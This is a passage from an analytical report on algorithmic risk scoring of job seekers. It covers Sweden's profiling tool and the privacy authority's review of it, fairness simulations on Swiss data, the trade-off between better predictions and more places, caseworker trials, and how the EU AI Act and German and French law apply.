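About 60% of participants in 2020 had been born outside Europe. This resembles the German simulation, in which a medium-risk rule selected foreign nationals more often than Germans. But the figure does not show that the tool favoured people born outside Europe over other job seekers with similar prospects. Many of Sweden's long-term unemployed were born outside Europe, and the trial drew most of its participants from people who had been registered for some time.

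Some caseworkers thought the tool overestimated the job prospects of certain people born abroad, whose poor Swedish they saw as a serious obstacle. Unlike the Flemish model, the tool has no direct data on language skills, and country of birth is a crude substitute. A woman who came from Iraq as a baby and went to school in Malmö has the same country of birth as a woman who arrived from there last year, so the tool probably underestimates the first woman's chances and overestimates the second's. A caseworker can correct an overestimate by withholding a referral. But if an underestimate put someone below the lower cut-off, the caseworker's only recourse under the 2020 rules was the special working group.

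Removing country of birth would not necessarily help, because municipality, occupation and schooling would probably act as proxies for it in a retrained model. The 2020 error is not a good guide to the effect of removing it, because the tool was then using the wrong country of birth in a model built to use the correct one.

### What a refusal costs

Participants in the first version were supposed to have an individual meeting with their provider at least every two weeks and one other activity a week. The providers' monthly reports recorded far fewer contacts, about 1.5 in the first month and 1.2 a month after that, but these reports had gaps and may have missed some.

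IFAU later tested the programme in a randomised experiment. *En effektutvärdering av arbetsförmedling med fristående leverantörer* (IFAU, 2024) compared participants with low support needs with similar people who received the agency's limited support, and those with high needs with people due to get its in-depth support. According to a reanalysis of the experiment by the employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv (2026), IFAU found that the providers' help cost more but did not lead to better results in work or education. On average, then, a person whom the tool wrongly turned away probably lost little, though the loss could still be large for someone who would have done well with a particular provider.

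The score also affects what the agency pays providers, which is lowest for participants at level A, the closest to work, and highest for those at level C. In 2020 a provider received 55 kronor a day for a level A participant and another 20,300 kronor if the person found lasting work or started a longer course. Providers' staff felt that participants were generally further from work than their level suggested, so providers may have been underpaid for some of them. Activities did not differ clearly between the levels, so the higher payments did not visibly lead to more help for participants further from work.

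Since January 2025 the agency has also published star ratings of providers. According to its *Beskrivning betygsättning leverantörer*, the ratings take account of participants' prospects, which the agency estimates with a model like the one in the tool. If that model is too optimistic about recent arrivals to Sweden, for example, providers that take many of them will get worse ratings than they deserve.

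### The press investigation of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026 the newspaper Aftonbladet published an investigation of the tool. According to *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI-profilering* (2026), an article in the trade union magazine Kollega, Aftonbladet's main claims were that job seekers are not told that the agency has profiled them with the tool, that lawyers at the agency have resigned in protest, that the tool is often wrong, and that caseworkers do not know how it works. Aftonbladet also described the tool as a "black box" that discriminates against job seekers (Lund, 2026, *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI*).

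Earlier research supports two of these claims, at least for the first version. Caseworkers told the IFAU researchers that they often could not work out why someone had received a particular result, and the tool was 68% accurate in the agency's own tests.

The claim that job seekers are not told is only partly consistent with what the agency publishes. Neither Kollega nor Lund reports a reply from the agency, but in its guide the agency tells job seekers that it profiles them, lists the data and explains that it compares them with people who have similar characteristics. In the 2020 trial, it also informed people about profiling when they registered. Still, general information on a website does not tell a person that the tool rated her as too close to work and that she did not get a place for that reason. Under the first version, such a person had to ask for the reasons.

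The claim of discrimination is the hardest to assess. The tool uses gender, country of birth and disability, but this alone does not show that it treats anyone worse, since a lower predicted chance of finding work can lead to more support as well as less. Testing the claim would require knowing how often people in each group were wrongly rated as too close to or too far from the labour market for the programme, and neither article gives these figures.

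### The privacy authority's review

On 5 November 2026 the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection, IMY, announced that it was reviewing the tool after tips from the public and the press. It had already asked the agency for documents. According to Kollega, IMY is examining whether using the tool is lawful and necessary, how it works, whether it makes automated decisions, and whether job seekers have been told how the agency uses their data. Linn Sandmark, a head of unit at IMY, said that job seekers need to understand how AI uses their data when the outcome can greatly affect their lives.

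IMY planned to start with a full-day inspection on 24 November, when six of its staff would go through the tool with the agency. The agency would have to demonstrate the tool in live operation and have technicians, lawyers and managers available to answer questions (Wallenrud, 2026, *Kritiserade AI-algoritmen granskas*). IMY would interview caseworkers online in the following weeks. There is no sign yet of any findings. If IMY finds faults, it can order the agency to correct them.

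The interviews may be the most important part, because they can show whether caseworkers really make the decisions. Unlike the Austrian court, IMY can ask caseworkers who have used a tool for years how often they depart from its results, and in which direction. If they still cannot refer someone who gets a negative result from the tool, the agency will find it hard to argue that the recommendation is only one part of the assessment.

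IMY also wants to know whether the agency collects more data than it needs. The agency's best argument for keeping country of birth and disability would be evidence that the tool makes more mistakes about foreign-born and disabled people without them. If accuracy stays the same without them, as it did without nationality in Germany, using such sensitive information would be harder to justify. The agency's legal basis for the profiling is public interest and the exercise of official authority.

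The legal framework may change during the review, because a government inquiry has proposed new rules for labour market policy, including the processing of personal data. In its opinion on the proposal, *Yttrande över Ny reglering för den arbetsmarknadspolitiska verksamheten (SOU 2025:74)*, IMY objected that the draft law limits the permitted purposes to "labour market policy activities" without defining those activities.

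IMY began an earlier review in June 2025, after journalists reported that the Swedish social insurance agency was using a discriminatory machine learning model to select people for fraud investigations. The review ended with the agency withdrawing the model, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*. The harm is less obvious with the employment service's tool, which decides who is offered help rather than who is investigated, so IMY may reach a different conclusion.

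## What changes when support follows the score

In the Swedish experiment, costlier help from private providers brought no better results, which points to a gap in the argument for profiling. A service that allocates support by risk score assumes that courses, hiring subsidies or coaching will shorten unemployment for the people it selects, but a high score is not evidence that they will.

### Risk and benefit

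Suppose 300 people register, 100 each with high, medium and low risk scores, and the service has 100 places on a course. The figures in the table are invented.

| Group of 100 people | Long-term unemployed without the course | Long-term unemployed with the course | Cases prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | 70 | 68 | 2 |
| Medium scores | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| Low scores | 10 | 9 | 1 |

A high-risk rule prevents two cases and a medium-risk rule prevents 15. A better model would not change this, because the scores in the example are already correct. If the course instead prevented 20 cases in the high-risk group, the high-risk rule would be better, even though everyone's score would be the same. The service can only find out how many cases the course prevents in each group by studying the course's effects.

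A serious argument for serving the high group anyway is that its members have the worst prospects, and many people believe the state owes most to those who are worst off, even if the same money would prevent more unemployment elsewhere. Someone who holds this view can accept every figure in the table and still prefer the high-risk rule. But if the course does almost nothing for these 100 people, the service would better meet its obligation to them by looking for a programme that suits them than by reserving seats on this one.

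Rambjer (2025) explains in *Prediction versus Discretion* that allocating support by risk also prevents the most unemployment only if the benefit of a programme falls steadily as a person's chance of finding work without it rises. Rambjer reports that studies generally find larger effects for people at higher risk, which counts against the Austrian reasoning. But these studies compare broad groups, such as people above and below the median risk. They provide little evidence about two people on either side of a cut-off, where the choice of rule matters most.

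A programme's estimated benefit also depends on when researchers measure it. *From Average Effects to Targeted Assignment* (2024), a Swiss analysis, estimates that programmes reduce employment in the first year and increase it in the third. One likely reason for the early decrease is that people on a course have less time to look for work. A service that only checks who is still unemployed after 12 months could drop a programme that increases employment later.

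### An invented employment service

*Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (Zezulka and Genin, 2023) compares a high-risk and a medium-risk rule in an invented population. Half the people are women. 60% of the women and 20% of the men have care duties, and 20% of each group have a good education. Everyone starts with a 50% chance of long-term unemployment. Care duties add 30 percentage points, and a good education and a place on a programme each subtract 20. Before profiling, the service gives places to 40% of people at random.

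Zezulka and Genin then fitted a logistic regression to this population and allocated places by score. The Flemish-style rule serves the 40% with the highest scores. The Austrian-style rule serves the middle of the ranking and uses a lottery because too many people have the same score.

| Long-term unemployed | Women | Men | Gap | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random places | 56% | 44% | 12 points | 50% |
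| Flemish-style rule | 52% | 48% | 4 points | 50% |
| Austrian-style rule | 58% | 41% | 17 points | 49% |

The Flemish-style rule gives a place to everyone with care duties and nobody else, so most places go to women. The Austrian-style rule excludes women who have care duties and little education, whose risk without a programme is 80%. Men with the same record can still get a place, because the regression uses gender and ranks their risk slightly lower.

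Zezulka and Genin's main point is that a fairness measure calculated on the scores alone would not distinguish the two rules, because both use the same scores. They argue that researchers should ask how a policy will change inequality after a service adopts it, which they call prospective fairness.

The Austrian-style rule has a one-point advantage in the last column because about 43% of people take part under its lottery, instead of 40%. The programme helps everyone equally in this model, so the overall rate depends only on how many people take part, and the advantage is not evidence that the rule is more efficient. The model shows how a rule can widen or narrow a gap, but not how large the effect would be in a real labour market or which rule prevents more unemployment.

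### The same rules on Swiss records

*From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods* (Zezulka and Genin, 2024) uses administrative records of people aged 24 to 55 who were registered as unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. It includes only the German-speaking cantons, because caseworkers in the other language regions assigned programmes differently. This leaves 64,296 people, and the simulation uses half of them.

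Of these 32,148 people, 41.4% were long-term unemployed, meaning they stayed unemployed for 12 months after a programme began or, if they had no programme, after an estimated date. The rate was 43.6% for women and 39.7% for men. The gap by citizenship was four times as large, at 51.5% for foreign nationals and 35.7% for Swiss citizens.

The simulation had four steps:

1. Estimate how each of six programmes would change each person's chance of long-term unemployment.
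2. Give each person a risk score, using only information available at registration. Gender and citizenship were among the inputs.
3. Put people in order. The Flemish-style rule starts with the highest score. The Austrian-style rule starts with people between the 30th and 70th percentiles of risk and puts everyone else behind them in random order.
4. Go down the list and fill the programmes until they have no places left, giving each person either the programme with the best estimated effect for them or a random one.

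Choosing the best programme for each person and choosing at random represent caseworkers with perfect judgement and with none. Real caseworkers may be closer to random. Zezulka and Genin cite evaluations from Switzerland, Belgium and Germany in which services' choices of programme did about as well as random assignment.

| Simulated result | Long-term unemployed | Gap between women and men | Gap between foreign nationals and Swiss citizens |
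|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcome | 41.4% | 3.9 points | 15.8 points |
| Flemish-style, random programme | 40.0% | 3.6 | 11.4 |
| Austrian-style, random programme | 40.2% | 3.7 | 11.7 |
| Flemish-style, best programme | 38.6% | 3.2 | 9.5 |
| Austrian-style, best programme | 38.6% | 3.4 | 9.7 |
| Flemish-style, best programme, five times the places | 34.6% | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Austrian-style, best programme, five times the places | 34.6% | 1.2 | 5.3 |

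With the best programme for each person, the two rules led to the same overall rate, and the Flemish-style rule left slightly smaller gaps. Zezulka and Genin conclude that withholding courses from people at the highest risk does not improve efficiency, although efficiency was the main justification for the Austrian system. Their result supports this, at least for these programmes and this outcome. But it only weakly supports the Flemish-style rule, which left a gender gap only 0.2 points smaller.

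The order in which people were given places mattered much less than which programme they got and how many good places there were. Matching people to their best programme instead of a random one cut the rate by about 1.5 percentage points. Offering five times as many places cut it by another four points.

On average, vocational and computer courses each lowered the risk of long-term unemployment by about 11 percentage points, and language courses lowered it by about 5. Job search and employment programmes raised it by 2 to 3. Yet 5,868 of the 8,363 places were in job search programmes, and only 869 were in vocational or computer courses. If every participant had experienced the average effect of their programme, all these places together would have left the overall rate roughly unchanged. With five times the capacity there would be more places than people, so the order of the list would mainly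 decide who got the more effective courses.

Comparisons between the rules are more reliable than comparisons with the first row, because the first row contains recorded outcomes and the others contain estimates. Estimates tend to smooth out differences between people, so some of the large drop in the citizenship gap may be an artefact of the method. The data are also more than twenty years old.

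### Forcing the scores to be equal

Zezulka and Genin repeated the simulation with scores that had to approximately satisfy a fairness measure, either statistical parity between women and men or equal opportunity, meaning equal false negative rates. The table shows the results for the Flemish-style rule with the best programme for each person.

| | No constraint | Statistical parity | Equal opportunity |
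|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term unemployed, current places | 38.6% | 38.6% | 38.6% |
| Gender gap, current places | 3.2 points | 3.9 points | 4.1 points |
| Long-term unemployed, five times the places | 34.6% | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| Gender gap, five times the places | 0.9 points | 2.6 points | 3.0 points |

Both constraints made the gender gap larger. Women had a higher risk in these records, and the unconstrained scores reflected it fairly accurately, so women got more of the places in effective courses. The constraints pushed women's scores down towards men's, so some of those places went to men instead. With the current number of places and the equal opportunity constraint, the rate for women rose from 40.4% to 40.9% and the rate for men fell from 37.2% to 36.8%.

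The constraints changed who benefited, but the overall long-term unemployment rate stayed within 0.1 points. Zezulka and Genin's figures therefore do not support their claim that the constraints undermine efforts to reduce long-term unemployment overall.

The finding applies only to groups that have a higher risk, receive roughly accurate scores, and benefit from the support. In the German audit, rules that prioritised high-risk job seekers selected non-Germans far less often than expected from their base rate, so a parity constraint would give them more places. A service has to know why two groups' selection rates differ before it can tell whether equalising them would help.

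### What the simulations assume

The simulations answer a causal question (what would happen under a rule that nobody has tried) with records from before the change. Zezulka and Genin prove that this is possible under five assumptions. The share of a group *a* that becomes long-term unemployed after the change is then the sum, over every type of record *x* and every programme *d*, of

P_before(unemployed | *a*, *x*, *d*) × P_before(*x* | *a*) × P_after(*d* | *a*, *x*).

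The first term is the risk for people with that record in that programme, and the second is how common the record is in the group. Both come from past data. The third is the chance that someone with that record gets the programme, which comes from the new rule.

Under the Flemish-style rule, the table's 52% risk for women in the invented service is the average of four groups' risks, weighted by group size. The 48% of women with care duties and little education get a place and have a 60% risk. The 12% with care duties and a good education also get a place and have a 40% risk. The 32% with little education and no care duties get no place and have a 50% risk. The remaining 8%, who have a good education and no care duties, get no place and have a 30% risk.

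The strongest assumption is that the records contain everything that influenced both the choice of programme and the outcome. If Swiss caseworkers sent the most determined clients to computer courses, and the records don't measure determination, the courses look more effective than they are. Zezulka and Genin reduced this risk by using details about each caseworker, and the caseworker's assessment of the client, when they estimated the effects.

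They also assume that a programme works as well after the change as before, which is doubtful when capacity grows fivefold. Four thousand people with a new computer certificate may compete for the same office jobs, and some may get jobs that others would otherwise have got. The new rule must also not pair groups with programmes they have never taken before, since nobody can estimate the effect of a welding course on women if no woman ever took one.

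The two remaining assumptions are milder. The first is that a person's recorded outcome is their outcome under the programme they took. The second is that the mix of people who register stays the same. Zezulka and Genin accept that this is not strictly true, because programmes change the records of people who later lose their jobs again, but they expect the error to be small.

Zezulka and Genin suggest that services may not need risk scores and could allocate places directly by estimated effect. Their results favour this, because matching people to programmes achieved far more than choosing between the two rules. But it would require good estimates for every programme, which are hard to get given the assumptions above. They also call their approach rather paternalistic, since it ignores what job seekers want.

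### Better predictions or more places

The Swiss simulation suggests that the number of places matters more than who comes first in the queue. In their 2025 study of how services find the worst-off, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues express the comparison between extra places and a better model as the prediction-access ratio,

(gain from adding places) / (gain from improving predictions).

A ratio above 1 means that an increase in places reaches more at-risk people than an equal increase in R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains. Under their assumption of normal distributions, the share of at-risk people reached is

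Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); √R²) / β.

Here α is the share of job seekers the service can support and β is the share at risk. Φ⁻¹ converts each share into a cut-off on the normal curve. Φ₂ is the probability that a person is beyond both cut-offs, meaning that the model selects them and they are truly at risk.

The table applies the formula to 1,000 new job seekers, of whom 150 are at risk. It compares adding 100 places with raising R² by 0.10.

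| Starting point | At-risk people reached now | With 100 more places | With R² higher by 0.10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model (R² = 0), 200 places | 30 | 45 | 54 | 0.6 |
| R² = 0.15, 100 places | 35 | 60 | 43 | 3.2 |
| R² = 0.90, 150 places | 120 | 144 | 150 | 0.8 |

In the first row, the service picks people at random, and even a weak model would help more than 100 extra places. In the last row, the model is almost perfect and the service has exactly one place for each person at risk, so removing the last errors would help more than adding places. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues therefore call prediction a first- and last-mile effort. Most real systems resemble the middle row, with a modest model and too few places.

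The ratio also determines how much a service should be willing to pay for more places. In the middle row, 100 more places are the better investment as long as they cost less than 3.2 times as much as the improvement in the model, for example less than 3.2 million euros if the improvement costs 1 million.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues then tested the idea on 553,980 unemployment episodes from the IAB records. Their gradient boosting model predicts how many days a person will stay unemployed, up to 24 months. They trained it on episodes from 2010 and 2011, checked it on 2012 and tested it on 2015. Unlike the models in the German audit, it was trained only on outcomes that a real service would have known by January 2015.

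The model had an R² of 0.15. With places for 10% of job seekers, the model reached 28% of those who became long-term unemployed, and with places for 25% it reached 56%. Bach and colleagues had reported 29% and 58%, so the unrealistic training data in the German audit probably made little difference. Because the model's predictions are imperfect, the service would need places for about 40% of all job seekers to reach three quarters of the people at risk, although only 15% become long-term unemployed.

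The researchers compared a simulated rise of 0.10 in R² with adding places for another 10% of job seekers. Adding places reached more people unless capacity was already large. They also replaced the model with a decision tree only four levels deep, which fits on a sheet of paper. With the tree, the share of at-risk people reached fell by 1% to 8%. An agency could make up for this with some extra places, and caseworkers could explain the tree to clients.

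The argument ignores false alarms, which matter when appointments are compulsory. It also counts the people a service reaches, whether or not the support helps them. In the example at the start of this section, the course prevents two cases in 100, so doubling its places would still prevent very few. More places are a good investment only if the programme works, as the difference between Swiss computer courses and job search programmes illustrates.

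### Choosing data, places and goals together

In the 2026 paper on the design of allocation problems, Fischer-Abaigar and a partly different team treat the ratio as one case of a broader calculation. A planner chooses how much data to collect, how many people to serve and how much to give each of them. The researchers calculate the result of every combination under the best possible allocation rule, and they call the full set of results a welfare surface. The planner can then add costs and look for the best point within the budget.

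The best split of a budget between places and data is the one where the last euro spent on each achieves the same amount. If a service finds 20 more at-risk people with the last 100,000 euros it spends on places, and five more with the last 100,000 it spends on data, it should move money from data to places until the two figures are equal or it has no data spending left to cut.

For Germany, the researchers sorted the information in the IAB records into five groups: personal details and residence, the six weeks before unemployment, the last job, the employment history, and the history of contact with the employment agency. They added the groups one at a time, always choosing the one that helped most. Most of the gain came from the agency history, which includes earlier unemployment, benefits and programmes. The real cost of obtaining the data is unknown, so the researchers assumed for illustration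 that each group costs as much as places for another 5% of job seekers. At that cost, the agency should first obtain the most useful data and then spend the rest of its budget on more places.

The result is convenient for an agency, which already holds its own history with each client, but less so for newcomers like the nurse from Kyiv, who have none. The researchers measured how many at-risk people a model finds in total, and a model can do well on that count while giving the agency almost no information about newcomers. An agency that followed this advice would need to check the result for them separately. The researchers suggest that the same method could test the value of interviews and questionnaires.

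In a second case study, on cash transfers to poor households in Ethiopia, the best plan depended on the goal. When the researchers counted how many households below the poverty line a programme reached, adding recipients was worth far more than surveying more households. But at 13 dollars per survey and 100 dollars per transfer, the best plan was to expand both together. When they gave more weight to helping the very poorest, the best plan was to spend much of the initial budget on surveys.

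Like the first Ethiopian calculation, the German one counts people without weighting them by how long they are unemployed. Someone unemployed for 13 months counts as much as someone unemployed for five years, and someone unemployed for 11 months does not count. A service that cared most about very long unemployment might find better predictions more valuable than the German results suggest.

### Trials with real caseworkers

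All these calculations assume that support is allocated as the rule prescribes. In two Swiss trials, caseworkers saw a prediction and then decided for themselves, and neither trial changed the allocation of support as its designers had hoped.

*Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) tested a tool that estimated programme effects, which is closer to what Zezulka and Genin recommend than a risk score. A random half of the caseworkers in several offices had access to it, and the other half were the comparison group. According to J-PAL's *Targeting Labor Market Programs to Jobseekers Who Need Them Most in Switzerland*, the caseworkers who had the tool largely ignored it, and it did not affect which programmes they chose. The trial therefore could not show whether the estimates were any good. Behncke and colleagues also note that caseworkers in other countries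 seem to have been hostile to such systems.

The other trial took place in the canton of Fribourg, where caseworkers tended to expect their clients to find work sooner than they did. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *Algorithmic Profiling and the Beliefs of Caseworkers and Jobseekers*, the trial aimed to correct these expectations with a prediction, so that people at risk would get support earlier. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) covers 3,183 job seekers and 86 caseworkers between October 2013 and February 2014. The model predicted how long every job seeker would be unemployed, but caseworkers saw the prediction for only a random half of them. Each caseworker had clients in both halves, so a strict or generous caseworker could not distort the comparison.

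Caseworkers paid attention to the predictions but gave more time to people with short predicted unemployment, the opposite of what the canton intended. They were more likely to arrange a second meeting with these clients within a month. These clients lowered the wage they were willing to accept and left unemployment faster, and their later wages were no lower. The effect was largest when the caseworker had also expected a short spell of unemployment.

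Arni and Körtner propose that caseworkers acted this way because the prediction created a benchmark. If the model expected a client to find work in three months and the client is still unemployed after six, a supervisor can blame the caseworker. If the model expected a year, six months of unemployment is no surprise. They argue that this was not cream-skimming, the preference for easy clients that bonuses encouraged in Poland, because caseworkers who saw no prediction did not give more time to the clients they themselves thought would find work quickly. Swiss supervisors monitor results closely enough to make the benchmark explanation plausible, but it is less certain than the finding because the trial measured behaviour, not motives.

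Showing risk scores to staff without deciding how they should act on them may not help the people at high risk. A caseworker who sees a score of 80% may try harder, or may use it as an excuse to do less. A fixed allocation rule would avoid this problem but would remove the caseworker's discretion.

Rambjer's study of Sweden measures the effect of caseworkers' discretion when the service does have a rule. Job seekers who booked a first remote meeting in 2022 could not choose their caseworker, so the matching was close to random, although the study was not a trial. The tool recommended that people either search on their own or join a programme.

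Researchers can observe how people manage without a programme only among those who did not get one. Rambjer therefore measured how many of the people whom caseworkers left to search alone found work. If a service leaves the right people alone, most of them find jobs. If the agency had strictly followed the tool, the share finding work would have been 1.3 percentage points higher, or roughly 59% instead of 58%. Only a fifth of the caseworkers did better than the tool.

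Departures from the recommendation also lowered employment overall, so caseworkers did not get better results by giving less weight to need. Poor prediction does not fully explain the departures either, because when caseworkers left people to search alone expecting them to find work, they were right more often than expected by chance. Rambjer concludes that caseworkers were probably pursuing other aims as well.

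One such aim may have been balance between groups. Rambjer found that the tool recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their chances of finding work justified, and to people born in Sweden less often than theirs did. Caseworkers partly corrected this by sending more Swedish-born people to programmes. This made the allocation fairer by the usual measures, but employment then fell among the Swedish-born and did not change among immigrants.

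## Legal rules for public profiling of job seekers

When Swedish caseworkers evened out the allocation of support between immigrants and people born in Sweden, employment fell. The law limits who may make such a trade-off and which data they may use. Courts have so far decided profiling cases on data protection grounds. Poland's tribunal required a statute for profiling, and Austria's courts asked under Article 22 of the GDPR whether caseworkers really made the decisions. Sweden's privacy authority is now examining the Swedish employment agency's tool. The court rulings did not settle whether the scores treated women or foreign nationals unfairly, which depends on equality law. From late 2027, a service will probably also have to comply with the main duties in the EU's AI Act.

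### Is a scoring system high-risk?

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, most of which fall under the uses listed in its Annex III. The entry on employment covers systems that recruit or select people, for example by filtering applications or evaluating candidates, and systems that manage workers. It probably applies when an employment service ranks candidates for a vacancy, but it is a poor fit for a model that helps decide who gets a training course, because nobody is being hired.

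The entry on public assistance fits better. It covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for "essential public assistance benefits and services", or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Act's preamble says these include social services that protect people who lose their jobs. An employment service could still argue that a retraining course isn't essential, since nobody has a legal right to one, or that a score which only sets the date of a first phone call doesn't evaluate eligibility. The Flemish model as VDAB planned to use it in 2018 is therefore a doubtful case. The Austrian model is a much clearer one, because people in its low group lost access to the most expensive training.

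A third entry covers systems that determine access to vocational training institutions or assign people to them. It could apply to a rule that reserves retraining courses for people with medium scores.

The Act exempts systems listed in Annex III from its high-risk category if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they only prepare a human assessment. An employment service whose caseworkers make the final decision would probably claim this exemption, but it is not available for systems that profile people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which includes automated predictions of a person's economic situation or performance at work, and a risk score almost certainly meets it. Profiling only removes the exemption, so a scoring system that Annex III does not cover is not high-risk, even if it profiles everyone who registers.

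The type of model could also matter, because the Act applies only to systems that infer how to produce their results. It does not cover rules that people wrote entirely by hand, so the Polish points formula would probably have been outside it. Logistic regression is harder to classify because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some established uses of it, but a model that learns its weights from job seekers' records does infer something from data. It would be odd if a service could avoid the Act by choosing regression, since losing a course because of a 24% score affects a client equally whichever method produced the score.

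### Duties and dates

An employment service that builds and uses its own model is both a provider and a deployer under the Act, so it has the duties of both. The table lists the duties that matter most for job seekers.

| Duty | What it would require of an employment service |
|---|---|
| Data quality | Train on relevant and sufficiently representative records, and check them for biases that could lead to discrimination |
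| Human oversight | Give trained staff the ability to understand, disregard and override a score, and make them aware that people tend to rely on such results too much |
| Logging | Record how the system operates and keep the logs for at least six months |
| Registration | Enter the system, and the service's own use of it, in an EU database |
| Assessment of effects on fundamental rights | Before first use, describe which groups the system is likely to affect, what harm it could do them, who oversees it and how people can complain, and notify the supervisory authority |
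| Information and explanation | Tell people that the system is used in decisions about them, and explain its role on request if a decision significantly affects them |

The duty on data quality would have been relevant to the German models. Non-Germans made up 21% of new unemployment episodes in 2016 but only about half that share in the training data. Records that represent past job seekers well can represent current ones badly, so a service would have to check its data more than once.

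The GDPR gives special protection to data on ethnic origin and health, but not to data on gender or nationality. A German employment service could therefore compare error rates by gender and nationality without relying on the AI Act's special permission to use sensitive data for detecting bias. For these groups, privacy law is less of an obstacle to bias testing than developers sometimes argue.

The Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to override it in any particular situation. The rules Sweden used in 2020 would probably not meet this requirement, because caseworkers could reject a positive result on their own but needed approval to change a negative one.

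The right to an explanation goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR because it applies to decisions based on a system's result even if a person was involved. A woman whose caseworker looked at her score, agreed with it and refused her a course could ask what part the score played in the refusal. The Act doesn't entitle her to the course or a new score.

The Act also has two weaknesses as protection against unfair allocation. For these uses, the provider generally assesses its own system, so no outside body has to approve it before use. The Act also sets no limit on how much error rates may differ between groups. A service could find that its model misses 82% of the foreign nationals who become long-term unemployed and 68% of the Germans who do, document the gap and the steps taken to reduce it, and argue that it has complied.

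An amendment adopted in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then fall under the duties only once their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Swedish and Flemish tools could therefore run for several more years without meeting these requirements. The GDPR already requires a service to assess the risks of large-scale profiling before starting it.

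### Which equality rules bind the German service?

Article 3 of the German constitution binds the Federal Employment Agency directly. The first paragraph makes everyone equal before the law. The second requires the state to promote equality between women and men in practice and to work towards removing existing disadvantages. The third forbids the state to favour or disfavour anyone because of sex, parentage, race, language, homeland and origin, faith, or religious or political opinions, or to disfavour anyone because of a disability.

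Nationality is not on that list. Kern and colleagues chose their protected attributes with reference to Article 3, but the article protects gender much more firmly than citizenship. Foreign nationals can still rely on its first paragraph. In 2012 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a Bavarian rule that excluded most people from outside the EU from a childcare benefit. The court confirmed that the constitution doesn't ban distinctions by nationality as such, but it demanded a strong justification, partly because people cannot easily change their nationality.

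EU citizens have a more specific right under Article 5 of Regulation 492/2011, which requires each member state's employment offices to give job seekers from other member states the same assistance as its own nationals. A German model that lowered a Romanian's chance of a course because of her nationality would be very hard to defend under this rule. EU asylum law also gives recognised refugees access to employment offices' counselling and training on terms equivalent to those for nationals. Other foreign nationals depend more on their residence status and on Article 3. The law therefore protects members of the audit's single "non-German" group to different degrees.

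The law protects ethnic origin fully and nationality only in part, but it is harder to prove that a model has disadvantaged people because of their ethnic origin. In 2017 the Court of Justice considered the case of a Danish lender that had demanded extra identification from a customer born outside the EU. It held that country of birth alone does not establish a person's ethnic origin. A claimant who showed that a German rule flagged 5% of non-Germans and 11% of Germans would face a similar difficulty, because the agency's records contain nationality but not ethnic origin.

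In employment services, Section 19a of Book IV of the Social Code forbids disadvantaging people in access to career guidance, training and retraining on grounds of race or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age or sexual identity. Age may cause the most legal difficulty because it was the most important predictor in the two tree-based German models. Using it may bring older people more support if the service targets people at high risk, but could exclude them from courses if it targets those at medium risk. The service would then need a better reason for excluding them than the model's accuracy.

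Section 1(2), number 4, of Book III sets out the duty behind the targets for supporting women and also requires the agency to work to remove existing disadvantages. These duties give a service a legal reason to act on women's higher risk scores when a high score brings support, but not to use a gender weight that pushes a woman below the lower cut-off of a medium-risk rule, as the published Austrian model could have done.

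Indirect discrimination is the more likely problem, since a service can leave gender out of its model. It occurs when a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the service cannot show that the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Saving scarce places for people who need them is a legitimate aim. Whether a cut-off is necessary depends on the alternatives, which can have drawbacks, as the adjusted predictions in the Austrian reconstruction did. A court's decision to accept or reject the unadjusted model could reasonably depend on whether the service had tested the alternative.

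### The reform that leaves algorithms out

Germany's best-known equality law, the General Equal Treatment Act (AGG), mainly covers employers, landlords and other private parties. Lorch and Streitbörger (2026) write in *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern* that the government's 2026 reform draft doesn't deal with algorithmic discrimination. They give the example of a delivery company whose biometric identity check failed to recognise a Black driver and locked him out of his work account. Such failures happen because facial recognition makes more errors with groups that are rare in its training data.

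The reform would have only a limited effect on the scoring of job seekers. For benefits under the Social Code, the AGG refers to the code's own bans on discrimination, so a client refused a course by the agency would mostly have to rely on those. But the AGG governs employers who screen applicants with software. Any unfair rejections by their systems lengthen unemployment and show up in the employment service's records, just as a human recruiter's rejections do.

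Defenders of the draft could reply that the existing definitions are enough, since a rule that puts women at a disadvantage is indirect discrimination whether a manager or a computer applies it. The existing law is weaker on evidence. Under the AGG, the burden of proof shifts to the other side once a claimant shows facts that suggest discrimination. A rejected applicant can sometimes point to a remark in an interview or an advertisement that asks for "young" staff. Someone rejected by a model usually sees only her own result, and finding a pattern requires comparing thousands of results. A right to information about those results would help her more than a new definition.

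### Who can look inside?

France has gone further than most countries in giving citizens a legal right to see public algorithms. Source code counts as an administrative document there, and larger public bodies must publish the main rules of the algorithms on which they base decisions about individuals. In practice, this right can achieve little. France Travail, the French public employment service, left every request for the source code of its AI systems unanswered, according to Leclerc (2026) in *France Travail utilise désormais un algorithme pour noter chaque demandeur d'emploi*. It also gave the commission on access to documents no reasons for refusing the requests about two of these systems, a tool that preselects candidates and an assistant for advisers.

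In its ethics charter, Pôle emploi, renamed France Travail in 2024, promised to develop its algorithms within a lasting ethical framework. It began working on AI to support its operations in 2018, according to JILPT (2025), a Japanese labour research institute. The agency's ethics committee reviews its AI projects, but the public learned of the projects described below through leaked committee papers. A request for information about the algorithm in an earlier trial of job-search checks led to the release of papers including June 2024 slides on how the checks would change, now in Ma Dada's *Evolutions du contrôle de la recherche d’emploi* (2024).

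During the debate on the 2023 full employment bill, opposition members of parliament proposed compulsory disclosure of the computer system used to check job seekers (Delaporte, Aviragnet and colleagues, *Amendement n° 708*). Parliament rejected the amendment.

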